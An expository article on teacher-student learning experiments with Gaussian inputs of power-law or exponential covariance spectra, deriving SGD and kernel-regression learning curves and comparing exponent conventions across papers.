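# Gaussian Inputs with Power-Law and Exponential Covariance Spectra as a Test of Learning Speed and Generalisation

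## Gaussian inputs with a chosen spectrum and a teacher that labels them

Machine learning theorists often study how a model learns by generating the data it learns from. They draw input vectors from a Gaussian (normal) distribution, label each one with a fixed function, the teacher, and train a model, the student, to reproduce the labels. In one widely used variant, the inputs vary far more in some directions than in others, and the variance falls from one direction to the next according to a simple rule, usually a power law or an exponential. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call power-law covariance "the standard testbed for learning curves and scaling laws in high-dimensional regression". Because theorists choose the rule, they can measure, and often calculate exactly, how it affects learning speed and the error on new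 examples.

### Covariance, eigenvalues and principal directions

Inputs with two components, x_1 and x_2, each with mean zero, have a two-by-two covariance matrix. The diagonal holds the two variances, and the off-diagonal entry is the average of the product x_1·x_2, which is positive when the components tend to rise and fall together. If both variances are 2.5 and the off-diagonal entry is 1.5, a scatter plot of the inputs is an ellipse tilted at 45 degrees. The variance is 2.5 + 1.5 = 4 along its long axis, the direction (1, 1), and 2.5 − 1.5 = 1 along its short axis, the direction (1, −1). These axes are the principal directions of the data, or eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the variances along them are the eigenvalues, λ_1 = 4 and λ_2 = 1. The eigenvalues add up to 5, the same total as the original variances, and the components of the data along the two axes are uncorrelated.

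Inputs with d components have d principal directions. Their eigenvalues in decreasing order, λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ ... ≥ λ_d, form the covariance spectrum. Inputs are isotropic if all the eigenvalues are equal, which makes the cloud of points round, and anisotropic otherwise. A Gaussian distribution with mean zero is determined by its covariance matrix, so the only choices are the spectrum and the orientation of the axes.

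Two families of spectra dominate the literature. In a power-law spectrum, λ_k is proportional to k^(-α). The exponent α usually exceeds 1, which keeps the total variance finite however many directions there are. In an exponential spectrum, λ_k is proportional to e^(-ck), so each eigenvalue is e^(-c) times the previous one. *Does the Data Induce Capacity Control in Deep Learning?* (Yang, Mao and Chaudhari, 2022) introduced the label "sloppy" for datasets whose small eigenvalues spread evenly over an exponentially large range, and later work uses the word for synthetic inputs with exponential spectra. The table compares the two families, both scaled so that λ_1 = 1.

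| Eigenvalue | Power law, α = 2 | Exponential, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| λ_1 | 1 | 1 |
| λ_10 | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| λ_100 | 0.0001 | 3.2 × 10^(-22) |

At the tenth direction the two spectra are almost equal. At the hundredth, the typical size of the input component (the square root of the variance) is about 2 × 10^(-11) under the exponential spectrum. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven digits, so a component this small is lost when added to one of ordinary size. Under the power law, the hundredth component is a hundredth the size of the first, which is small but still usable.

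The same difference appears in the number of directions that reach a given variance. For the power law with α = 2, ten directions have a variance of at least 0.01 and a hundred have a variance of at least 0.0001. For the exponential spectrum with c = 0.5, the counts are ten and nineteen. Lowering the threshold a hundredfold therefore multiplies the count by ten for the power law but adds only nine directions for the exponential. A power law leaves a long tail of directions still to learn, whereas data with an exponential spectrum behave much like low-dimensional data.

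### Teacher, student and learning curve

The simplest teacher is linear, with one weight w_k for each direction and output y = w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 + ... + w_d·x_d. Other teachers are small neural networks with random weights. For a classification task, the teacher computes a score for each class, and the label is the class with the highest score. The student may have the same architecture as the teacher or a different one. It is trained only on inputs and labels, without access to the teacher's weights.

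Test error, or generalisation error, is the student's average error on inputs that were not used to train it. A learning curve plots this error against the number of training examples or the number of training steps. *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets* (Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues, 2021) uses examples, while studies of training dynamics use steps. The two curves are quite different when a student trains many times on a fixed set of examples. In one-pass stochastic gradient descent (one-pass SGD), the student takes a small corrective step after each example or small batch and never reuses it, so the number of steps is proportional to the number of examples and the two curves are the same up to a change of scale.

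Spectral bias is the tendency of a learner to fit some parts of a target before others, in an order that a spectrum determines. The name comes from *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2019), where Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues used it to refer to the spectrum of frequencies. They trained a six-layer network on a sum of ten sine waves and tracked how much of each wave it had reproduced. The network learned the slow waves first, even in a second run where the fast waves had larger amplitudes, up to ten times that of the slowest.

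The same paper extended the idea to the eigenvalues of a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. A kernel's eigenfunctions are the counterpart of a covariance matrix's principal directions. Rahaman and colleagues added noise, made mostly of eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues, to the labels of handwritten digit images, and the network fitted the true labels well before the noise. Work with Gaussian inputs uses "spectral bias" in this wider sense, to mean that a learner fits directions or functions with large eigenvalues in fewer steps or from fewer examples than those with small eigenvalues.

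### The recipe

An experiment of this kind has seven steps.

1. Choose the eigenvalues, for example λ_k = k^(-2) for k from 1 to d.
2. Multiply them all by one constant so that their sum takes a fixed value.
3. Draw the inputs. For each direction k, draw a standard normal number z_k (mean 0, variance 1) and set x_k = √λ_k · z_k. The square root is there because λ_k is a variance.
4. Draw the teacher's weights at random, usually also from a standard normal distribution, and then hold them fixed.
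5. Run every input through the teacher to get its label, and add random noise if the question calls for it.
6. Train the student on these pairs.
7. Draw new inputs in the same way, label them with the same teacher and measure the student's error on them.

The recipe aligns the principal directions with the coordinate axes. This loses no generality if the student starts from random weights with no preferred direction and trains by plain gradient descent, because rotating the inputs and the teacher together would rotate the student's weights with them and leave every error unchanged. Optimisers that rescale each coordinate separately lack this symmetry.

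Without the second step, a steeper spectrum also changes the overall size of the inputs, and larger inputs by themselves speed up gradient descent. Worschech and Rosenow (2024), in *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra*, set the sum of the eigenvalues equal to the number of input components, which keeps the signal arriving at each hidden unit at a size of order one whatever the exponent. For exponential spectra, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, set λ_k = 50c·e^(-ck) in 200 dimensions. The factor c only roughly offsets the change in steepness, so the eigenvalues add up to about 39 for c = 0.5 and to about 9 for c = 0.001. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network during training, probably removes most of that difference in their experiments,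 but the difference would directly affect a student without it.

### What isotropic inputs and real datasets cannot provide

The older standard was the isotropic version of the same experiment, in which every input component is an independent standard normal variable and a fixed random network supplies the labels. Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2020), in *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks*, describe it as the canonical teacher-student model and trace it to the physicists Gardner and Derrida. The symmetry makes the mathematics tractable, and decades of work in statistical physics rely on it. Goldt and colleagues credit the model with many insights into generalisation, but note that the analysis depends on the inputs being uncorrelated, so it cannot account for even the covariance of real data.

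That limitation matters because images and text have very unequal variances, and a power law fits long stretches of their spectra, as *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) shows. Some phenomena also don't appear with isotropic inputs. Maloney and colleagues wanted to reproduce scaling laws, the power-law decline of a model's error as its training data or its parameters grow, and a linear model on isotropic Gaussian inputs did not produce them. Zeinalpour and Najafi asked when a linear model trained only on the predictions of another linear model is more accurate than the model that made them. It can be with a power-law spectrum, but never with isotropic inputs and no explicit regularisation (a penalty on large weights), because a limited sample then shrinks useful signal and inherited error by the same fraction in every direction.

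Training is harder to analyse mathematically on power-law inputs than on isotropic ones. In phase retrieval, where the student must recover a hidden direction from labels that do not reveal its sign, two variables fully describe training on isotropic inputs. Describing it on power-law inputs takes an infinite hierarchy of coupled equations, according to *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence* (Braun, Loureiro and colleagues, 2025).

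Real datasets have the opposite defect. Their variances are realistic, but swapping one image collection for another changes the spectrum, the labels, the number of classes and every finer regularity of the images at once. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025) gives a procedure for reshaping a spectrum that partly avoids this problem. The procedure splits each data vector into its components along the principal directions and rescales those components until the eigenvalues follow the desired curve, leaving the directions unchanged. The same operation could be applied to photographs, but the results would no longer be photographs, and their exact distribution would remain unknown. Goldt and colleagues regard the unknown distribution as the basic obstacle, since without the joint distribution of inputs and labels there is no analytical control over the test error.

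Two responses appeared at about the same time. Goldt and colleagues replaced Gaussian inputs with a hidden manifold model, in which a fixed matrix and a nonlinear function turn a short random vector into a long input, and the label depends only on the short vector. Loureiro and colleagues kept the inputs Gaussian but allowed any covariance matrix, and proved closed-form expressions for the training and test errors. Gaussian inputs with a chosen spectrum are a special case of their model.

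In this setup, the experimenter can generate unlimited examples, so a student never has to repeat one. The target is known exactly, and for a linear student the test error is the sum over directions of λ_k times the squared difference between the student's weight and the teacher's. A weight error in a low-variance direction therefore adds little to the test error. The experimenter also chooses where the power law ends. Maloney and colleagues found that scaling laws break down at a point set by the number of directions in the underlying data, which they could choose in their model but which nobody knows for natural images or text. Researchers can also check a derived formula directly, because a simulation can meet its assumptions almost exactly. Worschech and Rosenow, for instance, compared their predicted curve for a linear student with simulated training runs on 256-dimensional inputs.

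### How a steeper spectrum also changes the target

The formulas in the solution of Loureiro and colleagues depend on the joint distribution of the eigenvalues and the teacher's components along the corresponding eigenvectors. Two experiments with the same spectrum can therefore have different learning curves. The standard recipe also changes the teacher's components whenever it changes the eigenvalues.

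For a linear teacher, direction k contributes w_k²·λ_k to the variance of the label, and its share of the total variance is the target power of that direction. If the teacher has no preferred direction, all the w_k² are equal on average, and the target power is proportional to λ_k. A steeper spectrum then concentrates the label's variance in fewer directions, even though the rule for drawing the teacher hasn't changed. The next table shows the size of this effect for weights of equal magnitude and infinitely many directions.

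| Spectrum | Target power in the first direction | Target power in the first ten | Directions needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, α = 1.5 | 38% | 76% | about 5,900 |
| Power law, α = 2 | 61% | 94% | 61 |
| Power law, α = 3 | 83% | 99.6% | 6 |
| Exponential, c = 0.5 | 39% | 99.3% | 10 |

Raising α from 1.5 to 3 reduces the number of relevant directions in the task from thousands to six. If a student then needs fewer examples to reach a given error, the inputs may be easier to learn from, or the target may be easier.

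A smaller eigenvalue slows gradient descent along its direction but also reduces how much the error can still fall there. Worschech and Rosenow's formula for a linear student with a random teacher and a small learning rate includes both effects. The error is a sum with one term per eigenvalue, and λ_k sets both the initial size of its term and the rate at which the term decays.

With a nonlinear teacher, the output variance no longer splits into one part per direction. The problem remains, though, because each hidden unit of a random teacher responds to a weighted sum of the inputs, and that sum has exactly the composition shown in the table.

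Maloney and colleagues chose such a teacher deliberately, so that every label would depend on every direction and the task would get harder as the number of directions grew, as they think it must in a model of language learning. But a curve from their set-up reflects both the spectrum and a target that matches it. The same is true of a robustness check in *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification* (2026), where the teacher's directions are random relative to the principal directions. In that experiment, the early phase of training was longer with a steeper spectrum, but the design does not separate the effect of the spectrum from that of the accompanying change in the target.

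### A second exponent for the target

The remedy is to make the target power decay as k^(-τ), with τ chosen separately from α. To do so, the experimenter makes the size of the teacher's weight in direction k proportional to k^((α−τ)/2). Squaring this and multiplying by k^(-α) gives k^(-τ).

Suppose τ stays at 2 while α rises from 1.5 to 3. The teacher's weights must then change from a gentle decline, k^(-0.25), to a rise, k^(0.5). But in terms of the standard normal numbers z_k behind each input, the label is the same sum in both cases, with coefficients proportional to k^(-1), so the same draws give the same labels. Only the scale of each z_k in the student's input differs, so any change in the learning curve comes from the input spectrum. Varying τ with α fixed isolates the influence of the target in the same way. Rahaman and colleagues made the analogous separation for frequencies when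 they varied the amplitudes of the sine waves independently.

The gap between the two exponents measures alignment, the degree to which the target's power lies in directions with large eigenvalues. A random teacher has τ = α. If τ is larger than α, more of the target's power lies in high-variance directions than with a random teacher, which suits a student with spectral bias. If τ is smaller, more of it lies in directions the student learns late. With infinitely many directions, τ must exceed 1 for the label to have finite variance.

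Researchers have long used separate exponents. *Gaussian Process Regression with Mismatched Models*, an early analysis of a kernel method, gives the student's eigenvalues one power law and the teacher's another. *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (Paquette, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) does the same for a random-feature model, a student with a random, frozen first layer and a trained last layer. It calls the two exponents data complexity and target complexity. In *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026), the inputs and a linear teacher share their principal directions but follow separate power laws.

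Changing the inputs and the teacher's weights separately is not quite equivalent to changing α and τ separately. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) puts a power law into the teacher's weights in one experiment and into the input covariance in another. According to the paper, changing the covariance makes some directions more important than others and may make some classes more frequent, so the task changes along with the inputs. The training loss still fell as the inverse cube root of training time in both experiments, so the confound did not change the learning curve's exponent, at least for that classifier.

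### Converting the exponents

Papers define these exponents differently. Paquette and colleagues use α to describe how the size of an input component decays. The variance is the square of that size, so their α has to be doubled. Maloney and colleagues and Worschech and Rosenow write the exponent as 1 plus a parameter that need only be positive. The table converts each work's symbols into the α of λ_k ∝ k^(-α) and the τ of target power ∝ k^(-τ).

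| Work | Eigenvalues as printed | α | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeinalpour and Najafi | i^(-α) | α | α |
| Maloney and colleagues | I^(-(1+α)) | 1 + α | 1 + α |
| Worschech and Rosenow | l^(-(1+β)) | 1 + β | 1 + β |
| Paquette and colleagues | j^(-2α), teacher weights j^(-β) | 2α | 2α + 2β |
| *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* | k^(-α), squared teacher weights k^(-β) | α | α + β |
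| *Gaussian Process Regression with Mismatched Models* | q^(-r) for the student's kernel, q^(-r*) for the teacher's | r | r* |

A printed spectral exponent of 1 means α = 2 in three of these works and α = 1 in the others. A printed exponent of 0.75 means α = 1.75 for Worschech and Rosenow but 1.5 for Paquette and colleagues. Worschech and Rosenow themselves use α for training time, the number of examples divided by the number of input components. Zeinalpour and Najafi use "teacher" for a model fitted to noisy data. The other works would use the word for the fixed random vector that generates those data.

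## A linear student that sees each example once

The simplest case has a linear teacher, a linear student and noiseless labels. Let w*_k be the teacher's weight in direction k and w_k the student's. Under one-pass SGD, the eigenvalues and the target power determine the whole learning curve.

### One decay rate per direction

The loss on an example is half the squared difference between the student's output and the label, and we write δ_k = w_k − w*_k for the student's weight error in direction k. With learning rate η, a step subtracts η·x_k·(δ_1·x_1 + ... + δ_d·x_d) from w_k. Averaged over inputs, the products of different components are zero, because components along different principal directions are uncorrelated, and x_k² is λ_k. An average step therefore multiplies δ_k by 1 − ηλ_k. If η is small, t steps multiply δ_k by e^(-ηλ_k t) and δ_k² by e^(-2ηλ_k t).

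The test error weights each δ_k² by the variance λ_k. If the student starts with all weights at zero, this product is λ_k·w*_k² at the outset, which equals the target power p_k when the label has variance 1. The test error after t steps is

E(t) = ½ · Σ_k p_k · e^(-2ηλ_k t).

For a random teacher, Worschech and Rosenow derive the same sum. They also let the student start from random weights with variance σ², which multiplies the whole curve by 1 + σ². They use a different unit of time, but this only rescales t.

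The formula implies spectral bias in training time, meaning that the student learns directions with larger eigenvalues faster. To reduce its error by a given proportion, the student needs λ_1/λ_k times as many steps in direction k as in direction 1, which is k^α times as many for a power-law spectrum. With α = 2 and ηλ_1 = 0.01, the squared error in direction 1 falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 50 steps. The same reduction takes 5,000 steps in direction 10 and 500,000 in direction 100. The error starts falling in every direction at the first step, and the directions are learned in order only because these rates differ.

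Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, found the same independence for a linear student that trains on a fixed set of examples and uses all of them at every step. In that setting, the learning speeds depend on the eigenvalues of the sample covariance. Their inputs were isotropic, so the eigenvalues were unequal only because the sample was finite and random, but the effect on training was the same. The time to finish grows as 1/λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue. In directions where the sample has no variance, the weights never change from their starting values.

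### From a sum of exponentials to a power law

Each term of the sum decays exponentially, yet the total can follow a power law. At time t, directions with 2ηλ_k t well above 1 have almost no error left, and directions with 2ηλ_k t well below 1 have almost all of it. For a power-law spectrum the boundary lies at

k*(t) = (2ηλ_1 t)^(1/α).

The remaining error is roughly half the target power beyond k*. When p_k is proportional to k^(-τ), that tail is proportional to k*^(-(τ−1)), so the error falls as t^(-(τ−1)/α).

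An integral gives the same exponent and supplies the constant. Replace the sum over k by an integral and substitute u = 2ηλ_1 t·k^(-α):

E(t) ≈ (p_1 / 2α) · (2ηλ_1 t)^(-(τ−1)/α) · ∫ u^((τ−1)/α − 1) · e^(-u) du.

The integral runs from 2ηλ_1 t·d^(-α) to 2ηλ_1 t. While the lower limit is close to zero and the upper limit is large, the integral equals a constant, the gamma function Γ((τ−1)/α), and only the power of t changes. Worschech and Rosenow checked the error from replacing the sum with the integral and found that it shrinks exponentially once t passes 1/(2ηλ_1).

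A random teacher has τ = α, so the error decays with exponent (α−1)/α, which stays below 1 however steep the power law is. At α = 2 the error falls as one over the square root of time. It is 5.4% of its initial value when 2ηλ_1 t = 100 and 2.7% when 2ηλ_1 t = 400, so halving it takes four times as many steps. At α = 1.3 the exponent is 0.23, and halving the error takes about 20 times as many steps.

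Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) had already given the general exponent (τ−1)/α in *Learning Curves for Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Features*, and noted that it agrees with previous results on SGD. They approximated the sum around the direction that contributes most to the error at time t, which is k = (2αηλ_1 t/τ)^(1/α). For a random teacher, this is k*. In their simulations with isotropic Gaussian inputs, the error fell exponentially at a rate that depended on the number of dimensions. With Gaussian inputs whose covariance eigenvalues were k^(-2), the error fell as a power law that hardly depended on the number of dimensions. *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws* (2026) starts from a random-feature version of this model to work out how the learning rate should change during training.

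*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) proves upper and lower bounds for SGD that match up to logarithmic factors. One term of its rate is the power law derived above, with the same boundary between learned and unlearned directions. The other is proportional to η^(1/α)·N^(-(α−1)/α) after N examples. This is the number of learned directions divided by the number of examples, which is the usual form of the error from label noise. With noisy labels, a target that is better aligned than a random teacher would eventually lose its advantage, because the noise term falls more slowly than the rest of the error.

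### Where the power law starts and stops

The error follows a power law only between about t = 1/(2ηλ_1) and t = 1/(2ηλ_d), where d is the number of directions in the spectrum. Before this range, the student has learned almost nothing, even in its fastest direction. The power law ends when no slower directions remain to be learned. After that, only the slowest direction matters and the error is close to ½·p_d·e^(-2ηλ_d t), an ordinary exponential decay. The later limit is d^α times the earlier one, or about a million times for α = 2 and d = 1,024.

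This resolves an apparent conflict noted in *Stochastic Optimization Under Power-Law Spectra* (De Sa, Ahle and colleagues, 2026): classical convergence bounds are exponential, but observed learning curves are power laws. The error does eventually decay exponentially, but the rate depends on the smallest eigenvalue, and most training runs end long before that phase begins. The paper also shows that the same spectral exponents govern both plain gradient descent and SGD.

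The transition is gradual, so the upper end of the window depends on how much deviation one accepts. Worschech and Rosenow require the correction for the finite number of directions to be less than a tenth of the main term. For a random teacher with α = 2, the window then ends at 0.8% of 1/(2ηλ_d), and with 1,024 directions the power law spans a factor of about 8,000 in time. Their 2024 preprint used a looser limit of 79% of 1/(2ηλ_d) at α = 2, where the error is only about a fifth of the power-law value.

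The same preprint compared the integral formula with simulations in 256 dimensions, each with a different eigenvalue. It used a spectrum with α = 1.75 and a learning rate of 0.1, and averaged the curve over five random initialisations. The predicted exponent is 0.43, but by the stricter criterion the pure power law lasts only from about 10 to about 560 examples, which leaves little room to measure a slope. The published version used 1,024 dimensions, 15 initialisations and a learning rate of 0.01, and there the power law lasts from about 100 to about 63,000 examples. The integral formula also describes the bend where the power law ends, so the smaller simulation still tests the theory beyond the power law's range.

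Worschech and Rosenow report very good agreement with their window in two further simulations. The upper limits they mark on those plots are much later than the formula gives. They fall at about a fifth of 1/(2ηλ_d), where the error is roughly half the power-law value. A deviation of that size is easy to overlook on a logarithmic plot covering several factors of ten.

### Exponential spectra

For λ_k proportional to e^(-ck), the boundary between learned and unlearned directions moves much more slowly. Setting 2ηλ_k t = 1 gives k* ≈ ln(2ηλ_1 t)/c, so each tenfold increase in training time adds a fixed number of directions, between four and five when c = 0.5. A random teacher's target power also decays as e^(-ck), so the power beyond k* is proportional to e^(-ck*) ≈ 1/(2ηλ_1 t).

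The integral is simpler here than for a power law. Changing the variable from k to λ cancels the factor λ in the target power and leaves a plain exponential to integrate:

E(t) ≈ (e^(-2ηλ_d t) − e^(-2ηλ_1 t)) / (4ηλ_1 t).

For t between 1/(2ηλ_1) and 1/(2ηλ_d), the numerator is close to 1 and the error falls as 1/t, so halving the error takes twice as many steps. The decay rate c affects only how long the 1/t stretch lasts and how smooth it is. Widely spaced eigenvalues produce a ripple around the 1/t line, but the ripple is only about 11% even if each eigenvalue is a tenth of the previous one.

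In 200 dimensions, the length of that stretch varies enormously with c. When c = 0.5, the largest eigenvalue is about 10^43 times the smallest, so no training run will reach the final exponential decay. When c = 0.001, the flattest spectrum mentioned earlier from Mao and colleagues, the ratio is 1.2. Those inputs are almost isotropic, so a linear student's error would decay exponentially from the start.

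*Benign Overfitting of Constant-Stepsize SGD for Linear Regression* (2021) proves upper bounds for both families. After N examples, the error above the best achievable is at most of order N^(-(α−1)/α) for a power-law spectrum and log(N)/N for λ_k = e^(-k). The exponents match those of the random teacher, but the bounds apply to an average of the weights over the run and assume that the student starts at a bounded distance from the teacher. A student that starts at zero does not meet this assumption when the teacher is random with infinitely many directions, because that teacher is infinitely far from zero.

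### Steeper spectra and faster learning

A steeper spectrum slows the student in nearly every direction, even though a random teacher makes steep spectra look easy. With the total variance fixed and infinitely many directions, raising α from 1.5 to 3 makes λ_1 about 2.2 times larger and every other eigenvalue smaller. The student then needs about 15 times as many steps to learn direction 10.

The error still falls faster because those weak directions now carry less of a random teacher's target power. The student takes k^α times as long to reach direction k as the first, and the error left then is proportional to k^(-(α−1)). As α rises, α−1 grows by a larger factor than α, so the drop in error outweighs the extra time.

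Holding the target fixed reverses the result. The next table compares a random teacher with a target whose power decays as k^(-2) regardless of the input spectrum.

| Input spectrum | Error, random teacher | Steps to halve it | Error, target with τ = 2 | Steps to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, α = 1.3 | t^(-0.23) | 20 times | t^(-0.77) | 2.5 times |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | t^(-0.33) | 8 times | t^(-0.67) | 2.8 times |
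| Power law, α = 2 | t^(-0.5) | 4 times | t^(-0.5) | 4 times |
| Power law, α = 3 | t^(-0.67) | 2.8 times | t^(-0.33) | 8 times |
| Exponential | t^(-1) | 2 times | 1/log t | no fixed factor |

The last row shows the largest reversal. The student learns a number of directions proportional to log t, and the fixed target has power left in all the others, so the error falls only as 1/log t. Halving the error requires squaring 2ηλ_1 t, for example from a thousand to a million. For a linear student, a steeper input spectrum by itself slows learning. The speed-up with a random teacher comes from the easier target that the recipe produces along with the steeper spectrum.

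Bordelon and Pehlevan saw the effects of both exponents in neural networks of width 500. They described these networks by the eigenvalues of a kernel that approximates how very wide networks train. On handwritten digits, the target power was nearly the same for networks of different depths, but the deeper networks had eigenvalues that decayed more slowly, and they trained faster. On a set of small colour photographs, a convolutional network had a better exponent than a fully connected one because its target power decayed faster. The slopes followed (τ−1)/α in both experiments, although the networks trained on finite datasets and the formula assumes fresh examples.

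### Larger learning rates

The derivation so far follows the average step and ignores the scatter around it, which is legitimate only for a small learning rate or a large batch. Bordelon and Pehlevan solved the problem for any learning rate at which training is stable. Let c_k be the average of δ_k² over possible training runs, and let each step use m fresh examples. For Gaussian inputs,

c_k(t+1) = [(1 − ηλ_k)² + η²λ_k²/m] · c_k(t) + (η²/m) · λ_k · Σ_j λ_j·c_j(t).

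The last term couples the directions because its sum is the total squared error on new inputs, so an error in any direction disturbs the weights in all of them. Each example gives the student only one overall error, which it corrects by adjusting the weights along every component of the input, including weights that were already right. These disturbances fade as the error falls if the labels have no noise, but with label noise, a constant learning rate leaves a residual error that further training does not remove.

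Coupling especially slows learning when inputs are isotropic. At the best learning rate, the error falls roughly as e^(-tm/d), so the number of steps needed grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, whatever the target. For a power law with α above 1, extra directions add little variance and so little scatter. With the largest eigenvalue set to 1 and one example per step, Bordelon and Pehlevan's necessary condition for stability rules out learning rates above about 0.002 for 1,000 isotropic dimensions, but only those above 0.96 for α = 2.

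The spectrum also affects the best batch size when the total number of examples is fixed. Smaller batches allow more steps but make each step noisier. For isotropic inputs at the best learning rate, a batch size of one is always best. In a simulation with eigenvalues k^(-2) and 100 examples in total, an intermediate batch size did best. Under Bordelon and Pehlevan's rule of thumb for a fixed learning rate, the best batch size is proportional to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smaller for steeper spectra. A calculation that ignored the coupling between directions predicted the wrong best batch size.

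Worschech and Rosenow derived an exact solution differently. The hidden units in a linear network add up to a single weight vector, so the solution doesn't depend on how many there are. The exact error is again a sum of decaying exponentials, but the decay rates are no longer proportional to the input eigenvalues and generally have to be computed numerically. In 128 dimensions with α = 2 and learning rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, the exact error was always above the small-learning-rate curve because of random fluctuations in the training path. The larger learning rates seemed to raise the error without changing its slope, though this is a numerical observation for particular spectra. The decay rates departed further from a power law when α was close to 1.

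### A student that can train only some directions

Worschech and Rosenow also studied a student that can adjust its weights only in the N_l directions with the largest eigenvalues, while its weights in the other directions stay at their random starting values. The error falls as before until the student has learned those N_l directions, then levels off at a floor set by the target power in the other directions. For a random teacher and N_l well below d, the floor is proportional to N_l^(-(α−1)).

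This exponent is α times the exponent for training time. Both laws describe the same tail of target power, but the number of trainable weights sets the cutoff in one and the number of directions the student has had time to learn sets it in the other. The number of learned directions grows as t^(1/α). More trainable weights therefore help only with enough additional training. At α = 2, doubling N_l roughly halves the floor, but the student needs about four times as many steps to reach it.

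Simulations in 256 dimensions with α = 2 and 50 to 200 trainable directions, averaged over 50 initialisations, matched the predicted curves. Worschech and Rosenow also ran the test on natural images. They then dropped the assumption that each trainable weight corresponds to a principal direction. In randomly rotated coordinates, a student with the same number of trainable weights always ended with a larger error, because its weights no longer covered exactly the strongest directions. This final error still fell as N_l^(-(α−1)). The time exponent (α−1)/α is also robust and reappears late in training in their nonlinear two-layer networks.

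Both laws assume an unlimited supply of new examples. Bordelon and Pehlevan extended their equations to a student that draws repeatedly from a fixed set of M examples. Such a student can learn only within the space those examples span, which has at most M dimensions. In their test on handwritten digits, the training error kept falling towards zero while the test error levelled off at a value that depended on M.

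## Kernel regression on a fixed training set

Kernel regression finds the best fit to a fixed set of n examples all at once, unlike one-pass SGD. Its learning curve plots test error against n, so spectral bias means that some directions take more examples to learn than others, rather than more steps.

### Linear regression on eigenfunctions

Kernel regression predicts the label of a new input x from its similarity to each training input:

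f(x) = a_1·K(x, x_1) + ... + a_n·K(x, x_n).

The coefficients a_i minimise the sum of squared training errors plus a penalty equal to a ridge parameter ρ times the squared size of the function. As ρ goes to zero, the student approaches the smallest function that fits every training label exactly.

The kernel is a sum over its eigenfunctions, K(x, x') = Σ_k λ_k·φ_k(x)·φ_k(x'). This is the dot product of the feature vectors of x and x', where the feature vector of x has components √λ_k·φ_k(x). Kernel regression is therefore linear regression on these features, with the penalty ρ·Σ_k w_k² on the weights w_k. Different eigenfunctions are uncorrelated over the input distribution and each has a mean square of 1, so the features are also uncorrelated and feature k has mean square λ_k. The kernel's eigenvalues thus play the same role as the input variances did for the linear student.

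For the linear kernel, K(x, x') = x·x', the features are the input components along the principal directions, and the kernel eigenvalues are the covariance eigenvalues. A linear student trained from zero by gradient descent on the n examples until its training error vanishes reaches the same solution as kernel regression without a ridge. For a nonlinear kernel, the eigenvalues depend on both the kernel and the input distribution, and have to be derived or computed. An important nonlinear case is the neural tangent kernel, which describes how an extremely wide neural network trains. From here on, "direction k" can also mean eigenfunction k.

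### The effective ridge

*The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) gives a short derivation of the learning curve. Suppose the labels have no noise and ρ is zero. The student's weight vector is then the projection of the teacher's onto the space spanned by the n training feature vectors. Averaged over training sets, the student recovers a fraction L_k of the teacher's weight in direction k, which Simon and colleagues call the learnability of that direction. The space has n dimensions, so the learnabilities add up to n. Simon and colleagues call this sum rule a conservation law. No kernel can be good at learning everything, because raising one eigenvalue increases the learnability of that direction and can only reduce the others.

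To find the shares, remove direction k from the kernel. Let φ be the vector of values that φ_k takes on the n training inputs, and let A be the n-by-n matrix of similarities between training inputs without direction k, with ρ added to its diagonal. A standard matrix identity gives L_k = λ_k·s/(1 + λ_k·s), where s = φᵀA⁻¹φ. When many directions contribute, s is almost the same for every k and for every draw of the training set. Calling its inverse κ gives

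L_k = λ_k/(λ_k + κ),

and the sum rule, extended to a nonzero ridge, determines κ:

n = Σ_k λ_k/(λ_k + κ) + ρ/κ.

The last term is the part of the budget that the explicit ridge uses up. The number κ is the effective ridge. The student has learned the directions with eigenvalues well above κ and almost nothing in those well below it. As n grows, κ falls and the student learns directions with smaller eigenvalues.

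The sum rule is exact, but the rest of the derivation is not rigorous for a general kernel. Simon and colleagues assume that replacing the features with independent Gaussian variables would not change the result. With a linear kernel and Gaussian inputs, the features are independent Gaussian variables, so the testbed meets this assumption exactly. About two decades earlier, *Gaussian Process Regression with Mismatched Models* derived an equivalent equation by approximating how much one additional example changes the average error.

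Without explicit regularisation, the student learns roughly n directions from n examples. For example, with eigenvalues k^(-2) and n = 100, replacing the sum by an integral gives κ = (π/2n)², or about 0.00025. The student then recovers 98% of the teacher's weight in direction 10, half in direction 64, 29% in direction 100 and 9% in direction 200. The recovered fraction falls gradually, but the direction at which it reaches half is proportional to n. For a general power law k^(-α), this halfway point is k = n·sin(π/α)/(π/α), which is 0.41n for α = 1.5, 0.64n for α = 2 and 0.83n for α = 3. For an exponential spectrum, it is almost exactly n.

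### The error in each direction

Two things contribute to the test error in direction k. The student recovers only part of the teacher's weight, which leaves an error of p_k·(1 − L_k)², where p_k is the target power. Its estimate also varies from one training set to another, because the part of the target it has missed distorts the weights it has learned. This scatter adds L_k²·E/n, where E is the total test error. Summing over all directions and solving for E gives

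E = Σ_k p_k·(1 − L_k)² / (1 − (1/n)·Σ_j L_j²).

Here E is the mean squared error, without the factor of ½ used for SGD. For a power-law spectrum the denominator is 1/α, so the scatter multiplies the error by α.

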